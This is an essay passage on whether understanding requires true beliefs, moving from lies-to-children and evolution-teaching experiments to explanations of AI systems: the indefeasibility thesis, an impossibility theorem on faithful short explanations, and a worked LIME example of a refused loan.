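Strict factivists can still argue that the false belief is only a route to true ones. Ross (2021), in *The Truth About Better Understanding?*, grants that the child understands more once she believes that humans descended from apes. But she will normally also come to believe that humans have non-human ancestors, that some of those ancestors were hairy and sometimes walked on two legs, that humans and apes have a lot in common, and that humans became what they are through gradual change. These beliefs are true, at least roughly, and Ross holds that the child's understanding consists entirely of them.

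Ross compares the child to a bartender in London who asks a stranger where he is from. The stranger says Helsinki, although he is from Espoo, a neighboring city. The bartender now has one false belief but also several true ones, such as that the man is Finnish and used to cold winters. "Espoo" would have been accurate, but a bartender who had never heard of the place would have learned less from it. Similarly, an eight-year-old may learn nothing from the phrase "common hominid ancestor".

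To show that only the true beliefs count, Ross imagines two children who both think humans descended from apes. One thinks it happened gradually, and the other thinks there were apes one evening and humans the next morning. The first child understands evolution better, though they share the false belief. Elgin could accept this, because she never denied that true beliefs help. So Ross adds another pair of children, who already hold all the true beliefs listed above and are otherwise identical. Someone tells one of them that humans descended from apes, and she believes it but infers nothing else that is true. Ross sees no reason to say that she now understands more than the other child.

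A child who learns that sentence will very likely infer something true from it. If she also concluded, say, that apes are the living animals most like us, Ross would count that as another true belief and credit the improvement to it. He can explain almost any benefit of a falsehood this way, which makes his position difficult to refute. His position also allows the teacher to use the false sentence, since he agrees that it can be the best way to convey the true beliefs.

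But Ross's list contains only true conclusions, and a child can also draw false ones from the same sentence. The child may think chimpanzees stopped evolving, or wonder why there are still apes if apes turned into people. Ross leaves open whether a false belief can reduce understanding, but suspects it does so only when it keeps someone from believing a truth. A teacher choosing a simplification needs to know both what pupils will get right because of it and what they will get wrong.

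### Measuring understanding with new questions

Rancourt (2014), in *Better understanding through falsehood*, proposes measuring pupils' understanding by asking them questions they have not met before, because they can memorize the answers to familiar ones. He pairs this with a measure of how well someone reasons about the topic, for example whether they can tell which facts are relevant. He then asks whether a person can do better on both measures by adopting less accurate beliefs.

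Rancourt imagines two students with the same mathematical ability who want to understand how the planets move. One has learned Einstein's general relativity, which Rancourt assumes, for the sake of argument, is exactly true. The other has learned Newton's mechanics and wrongly believes it is exactly true. Einstein's equations are so hard to solve that the first student gets nowhere, while the second works out orbits that are nearly right. By both measures, the student with the less accurate beliefs understands the planets' motion better.

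True beliefs can also make understanding worse. Rancourt's example is someone who knows the basic facts of President Kennedy's assassination and then learns that Kennedy's brain later went missing, which is true but suggests a cover-up. According to Rancourt, there is strong evidence that Kennedy's brother took the brain so that it could be buried. Someone who doesn't know this will start to doubt things they had right, and will give worse answers to most new questions about the assassination.

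A factivist might say that the Newtonian student succeeds because of a nearby true belief, that Newton's laws are accurate enough for planets. Rancourt answers that the student doesn't reason from that belief. Her calculations start from Newton's laws, and she could do them before she had inferred anything weaker. Ross, following the philosopher Paulina Sliwa, distinguishes being able to understand something from understanding it. On his view, the false belief gives the student only the ability, and she understands more once she has worked out something true. Rancourt thinks the ability is what matters, and that someone can have it without using it. So Rancourt and Ross can agree about everything the student believes and can do, and still disagree about whether to call the ability "understanding".

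Rancourt still thinks truth matters. Every false belief has some false consequences, so a useful falsehood will fail on some questions. For people of equal ability, he ranks true beliefs that they can use first. True beliefs that are too hard to use come second if the person also has a useful falsehood and knows it is false. Useful falsehoods that the person believes come third, unusable true beliefs on their own come fourth, and useless false beliefs come last. The physicist with the gas law is near the top of this ranking, and Elgin's schoolchild is in the middle. The child would move up if she learned that "apes" is only a rough description, even if she could not yet follow a better one.

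How well the schoolchild does on Rancourt's test depends on the questions. She will probably say, correctly, that her ancestors a million years ago didn't look exactly like her, but she may well say, wrongly, that chimpanzees haven't changed since then. Rancourt accepts that one has to specify the topic before measuring anyone's understanding of it. The child has a better understanding of the fact that humans changed than of how humans and chimpanzees are related.

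### Lies-to-children

*The Science of Discworld*, by the novelist Terry Pratchett, the mathematician Ian Stewart and the biologist Jack Cohen, calls such simplifications "lies-to-children". Kastens and Chayes (2011), in *Telling Lies to Children*, quote its definition of a lie-to-children as a false statement that leads a child towards a more accurate explanation, which the child can appreciate only if it has been "primed with the lie". This claim is stronger than Elgin's, because it implies that the child needs the false belief, whereas she holds that the belief is a useful step.

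Dana Chayes, who was fifteen when she wrote the piece with her mother, Kim Kastens, remembered the first such lie she noticed. Her second-grade teacher had told the class that you cannot subtract a larger number from a smaller one. You cannot take 3 apples from a bowl of 2, but 2 − 3 is −1, so a later teacher has to correct the rule. The rule can also cause mistakes sooner. A pupil who thinks you cannot subtract 7 from 2 may work out 42 − 17 by subtracting 2 from 7, and answer 35 instead of 25. The teacher could have told the class just as simply, and truthfully, that they would only subtract smaller numbers from larger ones that year.

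Kastens and Chayes accept that elementary science teaching has to simplify, and try to work out which simplifications do the least harm. They prefer leaving things out to saying things that are false. A child who learns that the moon causes the tides has not heard about the sun's part in them, but a later teacher can add that without saying the first teacher was wrong. They also want teachers to know when they are simplifying and to have a plan for what comes next. They warn against simplifications whose flaws pupils can notice. Chayes, for example, had learned that raindrops make a rainbow just as a prism does, and wondered why millions of drops make only one rainbow.

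A comment under the piece quotes a 2013 essay in *Science* in which Ravit Duncan and Ann Rivet say that school standards should include some inaccurate ideas, with an explanation of why each is useful. Duncan and Rivet study the sequences of ideas through which pupils come to understand a subject. Some of those ideas are inaccurate but help pupils to reach the next one. They report that people who write standards are reluctant to include wrong ideas, and that teachers worry about teaching them.

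A falsehood learned early might get in the way later, and research on evolution teaching gives this worry some indirect support. *Young Children Can Be Taught Basic Natural Selection Using a Picture-Storybook Intervention* (Kelemen, Emmons and colleagues, 2014) reviews studies in which high-school students, undergraduates and even teachers misunderstood natural selection. A common mistake is to think that giraffes got long necks because they needed to reach high leaves. Students who hold such ideas often improve only modestly, even after long courses. *Young Children's Near and Far Transfer of the Basic Theory* (Emmons, Lees and Kelemen, 2017) adds that these ideas probably never disappear completely, since professional scientists fall back on them under pressure.

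But no teacher gave the students these ideas. Young children tend to think that natural things exist for a purpose and that all members of a species are alike underneath, and between about six and ten they begin to combine such assumptions into theories of their own. A false sentence from a teacher might be easier to correct because fewer assumptions support it, or harder if it fits what the child already assumes. "Humans descended from apes" could fit in this way, since a child who thinks that animals change by turning into something else can easily take it to mean that apes turned into people. Researchers could test the worry directly by teaching some children a false version and others a true but incomplete one, then comparing the two groups when both later learn the full theory. Neither Kelemen and colleagues nor Emmons and colleagues did this, but they did find out how much of the true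 theory young children can learn without a false version first.

### The storybook experiments

In the United States, school standards put off a full account of natural selection until pupils are 13 to 18, on the assumption that it is too complicated for younger children. Kelemen and colleagues wrote a ten-page picture book to see whether children aged five to eight could follow it. The book is about pilosas, invented mammals that eat insects with their trunks, which can be wide or thin. The weather suddenly becomes much hotter, and the insects move into deep, narrow tunnels that only a thin trunk can enter. The thin-trunked pilosas eat more, stay healthier and have more young, who inherit thin trunks. Eventually most pilosas have thin trunks, although no individual pilosa's trunk changed.

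Suppose 10 pilosas have thin trunks and 90 have wide ones, and each thin-trunked animal leaves two young while each wide-trunked animal leaves one. The next generation has 20 thin-trunked animals and 90 wide-trunked ones, and the one after that has 40 and 90. Over four generations, the thin-trunked share rises from 10% to 18%, 31%, 47% and then 64%.

The first experiment included 28 children aged five or six and 33 aged seven or eight. They answered questions about another invented animal, heard the pilosa book, and then answered similar questions about pilosas and a further new animal. For half of the questions, the children saw two pictures, such as thin-trunked and wide-trunked pilosas, and had to choose which group had more babies after the weather changed and say why. The other questions were open-ended, and the main one was why pilosas now have only thin trunks. Nobody told the children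 whether their answers were right.

To get credit for understanding natural selection, a child had to know at least four of the five basic facts, explain that some animals survived better because they could reach the food, and show no sign of thinking that individual animals had changed. In a second experiment, one boy said that animals called wilkies had "evolved" longer legs. When the experimenter asked what that meant, he said that they "turn into" ones with longer legs. He got no credit for understanding the theory, even though he knew that the short-legged wilkies had starved and that the long-legged ones had had children.

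That second experiment used 32 new children and a revised book in which the change took many generations. The table shows the percentage of children in each experiment who explained natural selection correctly.

| Age and number of children | Before the book | Pilosas, after the book | New animal, same day | Another new animal, three months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–6, first experiment (28) | 11% | 54% | 43% | 43% |
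| 7–8, first experiment (33) | 42% | 90% | 79% | 87% |
| 5–6, second experiment (16) | 0% | 82% | 51% | not tested |
| 7–8, second experiment (16) | 38% | 100% | 100% | not tested |

Only 44 of the 61 children in the first experiment came back after three months. There was no comparison group that heard a different book, so some of the gain could have come from an hour of thinking about the questions. Such thinking is unlikely to explain most of the gain, because hardly any of the younger children could explain natural selection beforehand and nobody corrected them. The size of the effect is much less certain. For the younger children in the second experiment, Kelemen and colleagues estimate that the odds of reaching a higher level of understanding rose 42-fold, but with 16 children the plausible range is about 10-fold to 183-fold.

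Emmons and colleagues tried the idea in two classrooms at a New England school where 85% of the pupils qualified for free or reduced-price lunches. The 20 kindergartners were about six years old and the 17 second graders about eight. The children heard the pilosa book and, a week later, a book about dormits, which eat nuts. When the dormits' woods turn icy, most of the remaining nuts are on the highest branches, and dormits with longer backs can reach them. After the second book, the class discussed what the two stories had in common.

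The second graders learned the theory well. Before the books, 71% of them lacked even the basic facts, but after the second book all of them could explain how a new animal had changed when its food moved. Neither book covered animals that had to hide from a predator, but more than two-thirds of them then explained such a case correctly, and 63% explained a similar one a month later.

The kindergartners found it harder. After the second book, 35% of them could explain a new case about food, and 47% could do so a month later. On the first case about hiding, the share who lacked the basic facts rose from 20% to 60%. Half of the kindergartners tried to explain this case by what the animals ate. Emmons and colleagues suggest that two stories about food may have led the children to think that food is always what matters, though the children may also have known too little about camouflage.

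These books covered differences within a species, inheritance, survival and reproduction, but left out a lot, including genes and where the differences in trunk width originally came from. The animals were also fictional, as the researchers told Emmons's pupils after the testing. But the mechanism was real, and a child who learned it from pilosas could apply it to other animals. This is evidence, at least for natural selection, against the idea that children have to be "primed with the lie" before they can appreciate a more accurate explanation. The kindergartners' trouble with hiding animals suggests that a true but incomplete account can also mislead, when the learner assumes it includes everything that matters.

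The experiments do not show that Elgin's schoolchild could do without her false belief, because her belief is about where humans came from, and Kelemen and colleagues did not try to teach common ancestry. A teacher could tell her that people and chimpanzees are like very distant cousins, with the same great-grandparents an extremely long time ago. That is true and no harder to say than the sentence about apes, but someone would have to test whether an eight-year-old learns as much from it.

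### Pupils and users of AI systems

A child who learns a simplified account at school is partly protected from its faults, because her teacher knows a fuller account and chose the simplification with later lessons in mind, and another teacher will extend or correct it. People who receive explanations of AI systems often have none of this protection.

A teacher knows what a simple explanation of evolution leaves out, but for most neural networks nobody has that knowledge. The developers can read every weight and still not know what algorithm the network uses. In the X-ray example from the introduction, the company that sold the program might sincerely tell the radiologist that cloudiness in the lung raised the score, because it does not know about the letter in the corner either. By contrast, a bank that scores applicants by adding up points from a short table knows exactly what its explanation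 of a decision leaves out, so it can simplify as a good teacher would.

Without knowing the fuller account, nobody can mark which of an explanation's consequences are false, but researchers can still use Rancourt's test. They could give radiologists the explanation, ask them to predict the program's scores for new X-rays, and compare the predictions with the actual scores. The explanation about cloudiness would fail if some of the new X-rays had the letter moved or covered. It might pass if they all came from the same archive, and people would then go on believing it.

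Even schools may not correct a simplified explanation later. Education Week cites an article in *Science* which found that almost three in four American high-school students would get either no teaching in evolutionary biology or a version "fraught with misinformation". A pupil who learned at seven that people came from apes might never hear a more accurate account. For many users of AI, no later lesson is planned. Someone whose loan application fails may get one explanation and never deal with the system again, while a developer who works with it every day has many chances to notice when its behaviour doesn't fit the explanation.

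An explanation that nobody will correct later has to be good enough to keep. This strengthens the case for Kastens and Chayes's preference for omissions over falsehoods, since an incomplete account remains true even if nobody completes it. It is also a reason to state an explanation's limits at the start, because Rancourt ranks people who know that their useful falsehood is false above people who believe it. A warning may not be enough, though, because users often fail to notice the limits of a simplified model even when they have the means to find them.

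How a simplification is made also matters. A teacher who tells a class that the moon causes the tides has chosen to leave out the sun, knowing that its effect is smaller. When software generates explanations automatically, its errors can differ from one case to the next, and nobody has chosen them for being harmless. Deliberate simplifications can also fail. The Dutch modellers chose their 5 km cut-off for road pollution, and it failed because people used the model to compare roads with farms. Anyone simplifying an explanation therefore has to know what the listener will use it for.

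Schools and companies also have different incentives. A teacher has little reason to keep a pupil confused, but a lender may prefer that applicants not learn about an embarrassing factor in its decisions. Rancourt notes that politicians and advertisers deliberately spread misleading truths. A lender could do the same by naming a minor factor and leaving out the main one, and the applicant could not tell from the explanation alone.

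Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, propose Explanatory AI, a kind of explanation for people without technical training. When a system recommends changing a patient's medication, existing methods might report that age contributed +0.12 to the result, blood pressure −0.08 and kidney function +0.15. A nurse can't tell from these numbers why the change makes medical sense, so they would use language models to explain it in terms she uses at work. Such an explanation should put plausibility in context ahead of exhaustive detail about the algorithm, "while remaining bound by fidelity, truthfulness, and domain validity". In effect, completeness should be sacrificed before accuracy, as it was in the storybooks. For example, telling the nurse that "kidney function and age were the main reasons" leaves out blood pressure but keeps the two largest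 contributions.

Meske and colleagues based the proposal on a review of research on explanation and on interviews with six nursing staff and six AI experts in Germany. This is evidence about what such people want from an explanation, but the researchers have yet to test whether the explanations improve anyone's understanding. The proposal also leaves unclear what an explanation has to be faithful to. The researchers say that it need not come from a particular model's internal processes, and that it should show why a recommendation makes sense rather than how the model reached it. A language model could therefore correctly tell the nurse that weak kidneys clear a drug slowly, even if the system had based its recommendation on something else. The nurse would not know whether the patient's kidneys had affected the recommendation at all.

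## Listing every weight, an exact explanation that nobody can follow

If the nurse received a complete list of the system's weights instead of a language model's explanation, she would have an accurate account that she could not follow. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher argue in *What is Interpretability?* (2020) that the list would still be an explanation. They think people who call neural networks unexplainable are really complaining that the explanations are hard to understand.

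Erasmus and colleagues start from Hempel and Oppenheim's view that an explanation derives what happened from laws and particular circumstances. Suppose a steel ball moves across a table because magnets attract steel and someone has brought a magnet near it. A physicist could add the ball's starting distance, the friction of the table and the laws that relate force to motion. The longer argument is harder to understand, but its conclusion still follows from true premises, so it is an explanation if the shorter one was. They conclude that adding complexity does not by itself make anything less explainable. They call this the indefeasibility thesis and defend it for three later theories of explanation as well.

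Erasmus and colleagues apply the thesis to a network that researchers at MIT and Massachusetts General Hospital built to classify breast tissue in mammograms, because dense tissue is a risk factor for cancer. In clinical use, the network sorted mammograms into four categories and agreed with the experts 90% of the time. To explain why it called one mammogram dense, Erasmus and colleagues would list the image's pixel values, the connections between units and every weight. They would then add the rule that the network picks the most probable category, and anyone who did the arithmetic would arrive at "dense".

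A network of this design has about 11 million weights, and reading them at one a second would take four months without a break. The network uses most of its weights many times on each image, so processing an image of ordinary size requires nearly two billion multiplications, which would take about 57 years at one a second. A small language model has seven billion weights, which would take about 222 years to read at the same rate.

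*Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (Suzuki and Wang, 2026) gives a more generous estimate. Someone who read day and night at the usual speed for English would get through about 4 billion bits a year. Seven billion weights, stored at 8 bits each, come to 56 billion bits, or about 14 years of reading. The record for memorizing digits of pi is 70,000 digits, or at most 233,000 bits, so the weights take up about 240,000 times as many bits as the record.

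Erasmus and colleagues accept that nobody would understand such a list. Understanding, they say, requires an explanation and also something that depends on the person, such as the ability to grasp it, so a person can have an explanation without understanding it. They use "interpretation" to mean replacing a hard explanation with an easier one that is related to it in a known way. For example, suppose a network has learned to return the absolute value of any number, so that both 3 and −3 give 3. A simpler explanation, that the network returns whatever it receives, is exactly true for positive inputs but false for −3.

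### Laws and mechanisms

Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI*, replies that the indefeasibility thesis is either trivial or false. It is trivial if "explanation" means whatever caused the output, known or unknown, because every output has some cause. But Erasmus and colleagues mean explanations that somebody writes down, and Páez thinks the thesis is then false, because nobody can write down a true explanation that meets Hempel's conditions.

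One of those conditions is that the premises include a general law. Hempel held that a statement equivalent to a finite list of particular facts is not a law, and Páez points out that a list of weights is such a statement. But the general premise could instead be the rule by which every unit in the network computes its activation. The weights and pixels would then be particular circumstances, and the output would still follow. Hempel and Oppenheim divide the premises this way in their thermometer example, where the laws describe how glass and mercury expand, and the particular circumstances include the thermometer and the hot water. Páez could answer that a rule about how engineers build networks is not a law of nature. He notes that philosophers have no agreed definition of a law. A radiologist would learn no more from the printout if they did agree on one.

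Páez also denies that a network contains a mechanism in the philosophers' sense, because its units exchange numbers rather than physical quantities and the physical events inside the computer differ from one run to the next. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) defines a mechanism more broadly, as a set of parts and activities organized to produce something. Researchers find out what a part of a network does by removing or changing it and watching the output. If changing one activation reliably changes the answer, it makes sense to call that activation a cause of the answer, whichever transistors did the calculation.

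### Reading the weights

A more serious objection is that nobody can check which weights a network used. Páez writes that we have no direct access to a network's hidden layers, so a true description of the model exists but is "forever inaccessible to human subjects." If he were right, no written explanation of a network's steps could satisfy the factive requirement, because nobody could tell whether it was true.

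He supports this by pointing out that different weights can produce the same behaviour, which statisticians call the identifiability problem. As with the two summing programs, someone who sees only inputs and outputs cannot tell which steps came between them.

But developers have the file, so they do not have to infer the weights from the outputs, and they can record every activation as the network runs. Anyone can do the same with a model whose developer publishes the weights, such as those in the Llama and Qwen series. Suzuki and Wang treat the published weights and code as a completely faithful explanation of such a model's behaviour, although nobody could read it through. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so an exact account of one answer must also include the random numbers, which a developer can record.

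Páez's claim does hold for people who use a company's model over the internet. They cannot read the weights, and they have to trust the company about which model answered them. But this is because the company chose to keep the weights private, not because of how neural networks work.

The part of his argument that remains is that the weights are hard to interpret. In a linear model, raising one input by 1 always changes the output by the same amount, but in a neural network the effect can depend on the other inputs. For example, a unit might add two inputs, subtract 5 and turn negative totals into zero. If the second input is 0, raising the first from 1 to 2 changes nothing, because the total is negative both times. If the second input is 6, the same change raises the unit's output from 2 to 3. This is why the values inside a large network are so interdependent.

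Erasmus and colleagues would agree with all of this, since they also think that complexity destroys understanding. The two sides disagree here mainly about whether an unreadable list counts as an explanation. They also disagree about what this means for the factive requirement, which says that an explanation must be true. In his 2019 paper, Páez argued that opaque models make this requirement impossible to meet, and that researchers should aim for understanding, which does not need to meet it.

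That conclusion does not follow if the weights are readable but hard to interpret. An explanation can meet the factive requirement without being complete. For example, a hospital can test the single sentence "The letter in the corner raised the score" by covering the letter and running the program again. Finding such sentences may be very hard, but that is not a reason to accept false ones. Páez needs a separate argument that falsehoods help, and he relies on Elgin and Potochnik for it.

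### Understanding as successful use

Páez's positive proposal does not depend on his claim about access. He thinks researchers should stop trying to define "explanation" and instead ask whether users understand the system, which users can show by using it successfully. One of his examples is a subway map, which changes the distances between stations and the positions of the tunnels but must show the right lines, stations and connections. A passenger who uses it to get to the right station understands the network well enough. But the same passenger could go badly wrong by using the map to decide which station is within walking distance.

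Páez takes the idea of successful use from the philosopher Henk de Regt and from Kuorikoski and Ylikoski, who judge understanding by whether a person can correctly answer what-if questions. He adds other signs, such as being able to repair a system, profit from it or game it. The standard depends on who is using the system and why. A loan applicant may only need to know what would reverse a refusal, while a developer needs to know why accuracy fell after an update.

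The list of weights poses a problem for this test. Someone who has the file and a computer can change an input, run the network and correctly answer any what-if question about its outputs, but may still have no idea why the output changed. De Regt's stricter condition deals with this case. Erasmus and colleagues report that he considers a theory intelligible to scientists only if they can see its characteristic consequences without exact calculation. A person who has to run the network every time does not meet that condition, but knowing about the letter often lets someone predict which way a score will move.

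Páez draws on both accounts, but they differ on whether understanding requires truth. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski keep the factive requirement, since a wrong conclusion about what would happen suggests a lack of understanding. De Regt drops it and asks only that a theory be intelligible, internally consistent and in agreement with the evidence. Páez sides with De Regt, partly because many what-if claims are impossible to verify. That worry is reasonable for the climate, since nobody can set off a volcano to see how much the Earth would cool, but it is much weaker for a neural network, because anyone with access can change the input and run it again.

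Another advantage of the test is that researchers can apply it without asking people whether they feel they understand. Páez cites a 2021 experiment by van der Waa and colleagues on a system that gave people advice. The researchers measured whether participants could identify the factor that had decided the advice, and whether they could predict the advice in new situations. Examples of what would have changed the advice were no better than no explanation on either measure. Rules helped people identify the deciding factor but did not help them predict new advice. Many researchers never run such a test. Páez cites a survey of 117 papers that evaluated what-if explanations, and only 36 of them included a study with users.

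Páez prefers stand-in models, which are simpler models built to imitate the network, though he accepts that they are not strictly true of it. He quotes the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that an explanation with perfect fidelity would be the original model. The experiment with rules is a warning for him too. He counts the ability to predict as one sign of understanding, and people could use the rules to recognize a reason but still fail at prediction.

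### The 2026 impossibility theorem

A list of weights is complete but far too long, and Suzuki and Wang prove a limit on finding a complete explanation that is short. If an AI performs well in a complex environment, its explanation cannot be both interpretable and completely faithful.

Their definitions use $Q(y \mid x)$, the probability the AI assigns to output $y$ given input $x$. They measure performance by perplexity, which is $1/Q(y \mid x)$ for the correct output, so lower is better. The proof uses its logarithm, $-\log_2 Q(y \mid x)$, in bits. An AI that gives the correct answer a probability of 1/8 scores 3 bits, and one that gives it a probability of 1 scores 0.

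An explanation is completely faithful here if a program fixed in advance can use it to calculate the probability of every possible output to any desired precision. Suzuki and Wang note that the theorem also covers internal steps if one counts the internal values as part of the output.

They assume only that an interpretable explanation cannot be too long. This avoids the difficulty of defining interpretability and is enough to prove an impossibility result. The complexity of the environment depends on $C(y \mid x)$, the length of the shortest program that prints the correct output $y$ when given the input $x$. This length is called conditional Kolmogorov complexity. A string that repeats "01" a million times has low complexity, because a one-line program can print it. A long string of random digits almost always has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the string can print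 it.

Suppose someone knows the question $x$ and has a completely faithful explanation of how the AI responds to it. They can calculate the probability of every answer, and then give each answer a code, with shorter codes for more probable answers. A standard method gives the correct answer a code of about $-\log_2 Q(y \mid x)$ bits. The explanation, the code and a fixed decoding program are now enough to print $y$. But by definition, no program that prints $y$ from $x$ can be shorter than $C(y \mid x)$. If the explanation is $\ell$ bits long, it follows that

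$$\ell + 2\log_2(\ell + 1) - \log_2 Q(y \mid x) \ge C(y \mid x) + c$$

The term $2\log_2(\ell+1)$ accounts for the bits that mark where the explanation ends. The constant $c$ is the same for every AI, question and answer. Averaging both sides over the questions and answers that the AI encounters gives the general theorem. If the answers are complex and the AI assigns them high probability, $\ell$ has to be large.

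The table shows what the inequality implies for an AI that only ever receives one question, whose answer is a string of a million 0s and 1s. It covers three kinds of answer and leaves out the small terms.

| Correct answer | Shortest program that prints it | $-\log_2 Q$ for the best AI | Shortest complete explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "01" repeated 500,000 times | very short | 0 bits | very short |
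| A million new coin flips each time | about 1,000,000 bits | 1,000,000 bits | very short |
| One fixed string of random digits | about 1,000,000 bits | 0 bits | about 1,000,000 bits |

With coin flips, the best any AI can do is give every string the same probability, and "each digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1" explains its behaviour completely. With the fixed string, a perfect AI must store all the digits, so a complete explanation must contain them in some form. A successful AI needs a longer explanation when it has had to learn more, but unpredictable randomness doesn't add to the length.

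### Short explanations that the theorem allows

Nobody can calculate how complex a real environment is in this sense. Suzuki and Wang hypothesize that human language is too complex for a short program to handle well, and they point out that computers wrote poorly until very large models arrived. Their hypothesis is plausible, but the theorem does not prove it.

The theorem also barely constrains explanations of single decisions. A program can always print an answer by containing it, so $C(y \mid x)$ is never much more than the length of the answer. If the answer is "infected" or "not infected", that is about one bit. Under Suzuki and Wang's definition, "infected with probability 0.91, otherwise not" is a completely faithful explanation of the program's response to one X-ray, although it gives the radiologist no reason for the score.

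The limit matters more when explaining the whole system. If we treat a million X-rays as a single input and their million verdicts as a single output, the explanation has to account for all the verdicts together. It will be long unless some short program could have produced them.

How short an explanation can be also depends on what the reader already knows. The constant $c$ depends on the program that interprets the explanation, and a larger interpreter weakens the limit. If the interpreter already contained the million random digits, the explanation could refer to them. Similarly, doctors have years of training, so a few words may tell them what someone without that training would need a textbook to learn.

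Suzuki and Wang conclude that developers should explain only the parts of an AI's behaviour that matter for its use, and that regulators should expect explanations to remain unfaithful. Their proof supports the first recommendation better than the second, because an explanation can be less than completely faithful just by leaving things out. "The AI returns a stored string of a million random digits" leaves out every digit, but it is true and easy to understand. The theorem rules out short explanations that are complete, but an explanation can meet the factive requirement without being complete. Suzuki and Wang leave measuring the faithfulness of incomplete explanations to future work.

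One can also keep an explanation completely faithful by giving up some performance. The bank that scores applicants by adding up points from a short table can explain its system completely. If a neural network would predict defaults better, the bank has to decide whether the gain is worth losing that explanation.

### Compressing a large model

In a May 2025 critique of mechanistic interpretability, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott raised the broader doubt that large models may not compress into anything a person can grasp. Suzuki and Wang's theorem gives this doubt some support, since a complete account of a successful model may have to be long. But it doesn't show that researchers will fail to find shorter accounts of the behaviour they care about.

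Williams and colleagues reject Hendrycks and Hiscott's charge that the field is "reductionist". Biologists study molecules, cells, organs and whole ecosystems, and each level has its own mechanisms. A biologist can explain how a heart pumps blood without describing every molecule in it. Williams and colleagues think researchers can likewise describe a network at several levels, and should judge each description by how well it helps them understand causes and predict and change the network's behaviour. They doubt that there is a single correct way to divide a network into parts.

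This is a good reply to the view that an explanation has to start from individual weights. It is less convincing against the worry about compression, because a higher-level description could also be too long to grasp or fail to predict much. Researchers have fully interpreted some small networks, but those results do not establish what is possible for a model with billions of weights.

How much of a network anyone has to compress also depends on the question. DeGrave and colleagues could test the effect of the left-right markers without a short description of everything else their networks did. Predicting the score of any X-ray from any hospital would require knowing far more, and there might be no accurate enough description much shorter than the network itself.

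## Explaining a black box with a linear stand-in

A description of a network can be much shorter if it only has to be accurate near one input. Many tools rely on this to explain a single decision. They build a simple stand-in model that gives nearly the same outputs as the original for similar inputs, and then explain the stand-in. One of the best known is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). "Model-agnostic" means that LIME works on any model, because it needs only the outputs. A regulator could use it on a model whose weights a company keeps secret.

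### How LIME works

Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "wolf". LIME divides the photograph into patches and makes many copies, each with a random selection of patches greyed out. It runs the classifier on every copy and records the probability of "wolf". It then fits a linear model to the results. The model gives each patch a number, called its coefficient, and predicts the probability by adding up the coefficients of the visible patches. The patches with the largest coefficients are the explanation. For a text, LIME deletes words instead of greying out patches.

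Copies that are more like the original count for more. If $f(z)$ is the classifier's output for a copy $z$, and $g(z)$ is the linear model's, LIME looks for the $g$ that makes this sum as small as possible:

$$\sum_z \pi(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z)\big)^2, \qquad \pi(z) = e^{-D(z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

$D(z)$ is the distance between the copy and the original, and $\sigma$ sets the size of the neighbourhood. A copy at distance $\sigma$ gets a weight of about 0.37, and one twice as far away gets about 0.02. The user also limits the number of nonzero coefficients, for example to ten, so that the list is short enough to read.

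Ribeiro and colleagues designed LIME for local fidelity, which means that the stand-in's outputs match the model's near the input being explained. LIME never examines the model's internal steps. To test whether LIME finds the inputs that a model relies on, the researchers trained simple classifiers that used at most ten words to judge any product review. LIME found more than 90% of those words.

LIME's developers also tested whether its explanations help people notice a bad model. They trained a classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood on snow and no husky did, so that it would learn to detect snow. Then they showed ten of its predictions, including a husky on snow labelled as a wolf, to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. At first, 10 of the 27 trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as a feature it might be using. After they saw LIME's explanations,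 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The linear stand-in correctly showed which part of the picture mattered, which was all the students needed to know, even though it did not describe how the classifier worked.

LIME cannot describe everything a model might respond to. If a classifier labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no list of patches explains why, because every patch has that tone. And if the model's outputs curve sharply even near the original input, no linear model will match them well. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that LIME can at least measure how well the stand-in fits the samples and report this to the user.

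### A refused loan

LIME can also explain models that take in tables of numbers. It then makes its samples by adding random amounts to the numbers. Suppose a bank scores loan applicants with the formula

$$\text{score} = \text{income} \times (1 - \text{debt ratio})$$

and approves anyone who scores at least 3. Income is in tens of thousands, and the debt ratio is the share of income that goes on existing debts, so the score is the income left over. An applicant with an income of 5 and a debt ratio of 0.5 scores 2.5, and the bank refuses the loan. The applicant does not know the formula, but someone can run LIME on the bank's model.

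Four samples are enough to show how the fit works. They are all equally far from the applicant, so they get equal weights.

| Income | Debt ratio | Model's score | Line's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 0.4 | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 2.5 |

When income goes from 4 to 6, the model's average score rises from 2 to 3, or 0.5 for each unit of income. When the debt ratio goes from 0.4 to 0.6, the average falls from 3 to 2, or 5 for each unit of debt ratio. The best-fitting line is therefore

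$$\text{score} \approx 2.5 + 0.5\,\Delta\text{income} - 5\,\Delta\text{debt}$$

where $\Delta$ means the change from the applicant's own figures. (With two inputs it is really a flat surface, but "line" is the usual shorthand.) This is also LIME's limit for a very small neighbourhood. As Mittelstadt and colleagues explain, when the changes shrink towards zero, a model's sensitivity to an input becomes its gradient there, and the gradient of the bank's formula at this point is 0.5 for income and −5 for debt.

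The line works well for similar applicants. At an income of 5.5 and a debt ratio of 0.45, it gives 3.0 and the model gives 3.025, so both approve. At an income of 10 and a debt ratio of 0.8, the line gives 3.5 but the model gives only 2.0, so the line wrongly predicts approval. The size of the error follows from multiplying out the formula:

$$(5 + \Delta\text{income})(0.5 - \Delta\text{debt}) = 2.5 + 0.5\,\Delta\text{income} - 5\,\Delta\text{debt} - \Delta\text{income}\,\Delta\text{debt}$$

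The line omits the last term, so it is exactly right when only one of the two figures changes, by any amount. An applicant who raises their income to 6, or cuts their debt ratio to 0.4, scores exactly 3 under both the formula and the line. The line goes wrong when both figures change a lot. Anyone who knows the formula can work out the line's domain of validity, but people use LIME when nobody has a usable formula.

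The coefficients also depend on where the samples come from. If LIME instead used every combination of incomes 5 and 10 with debt ratios 0.5 and 0.8, the best fit would have coefficients of 0.35 for income and −7.5 for debt. Each pair of coefficients correctly describes the model's average behaviour over its own range, but an applicant who receives only the coefficients will not know which range that is.

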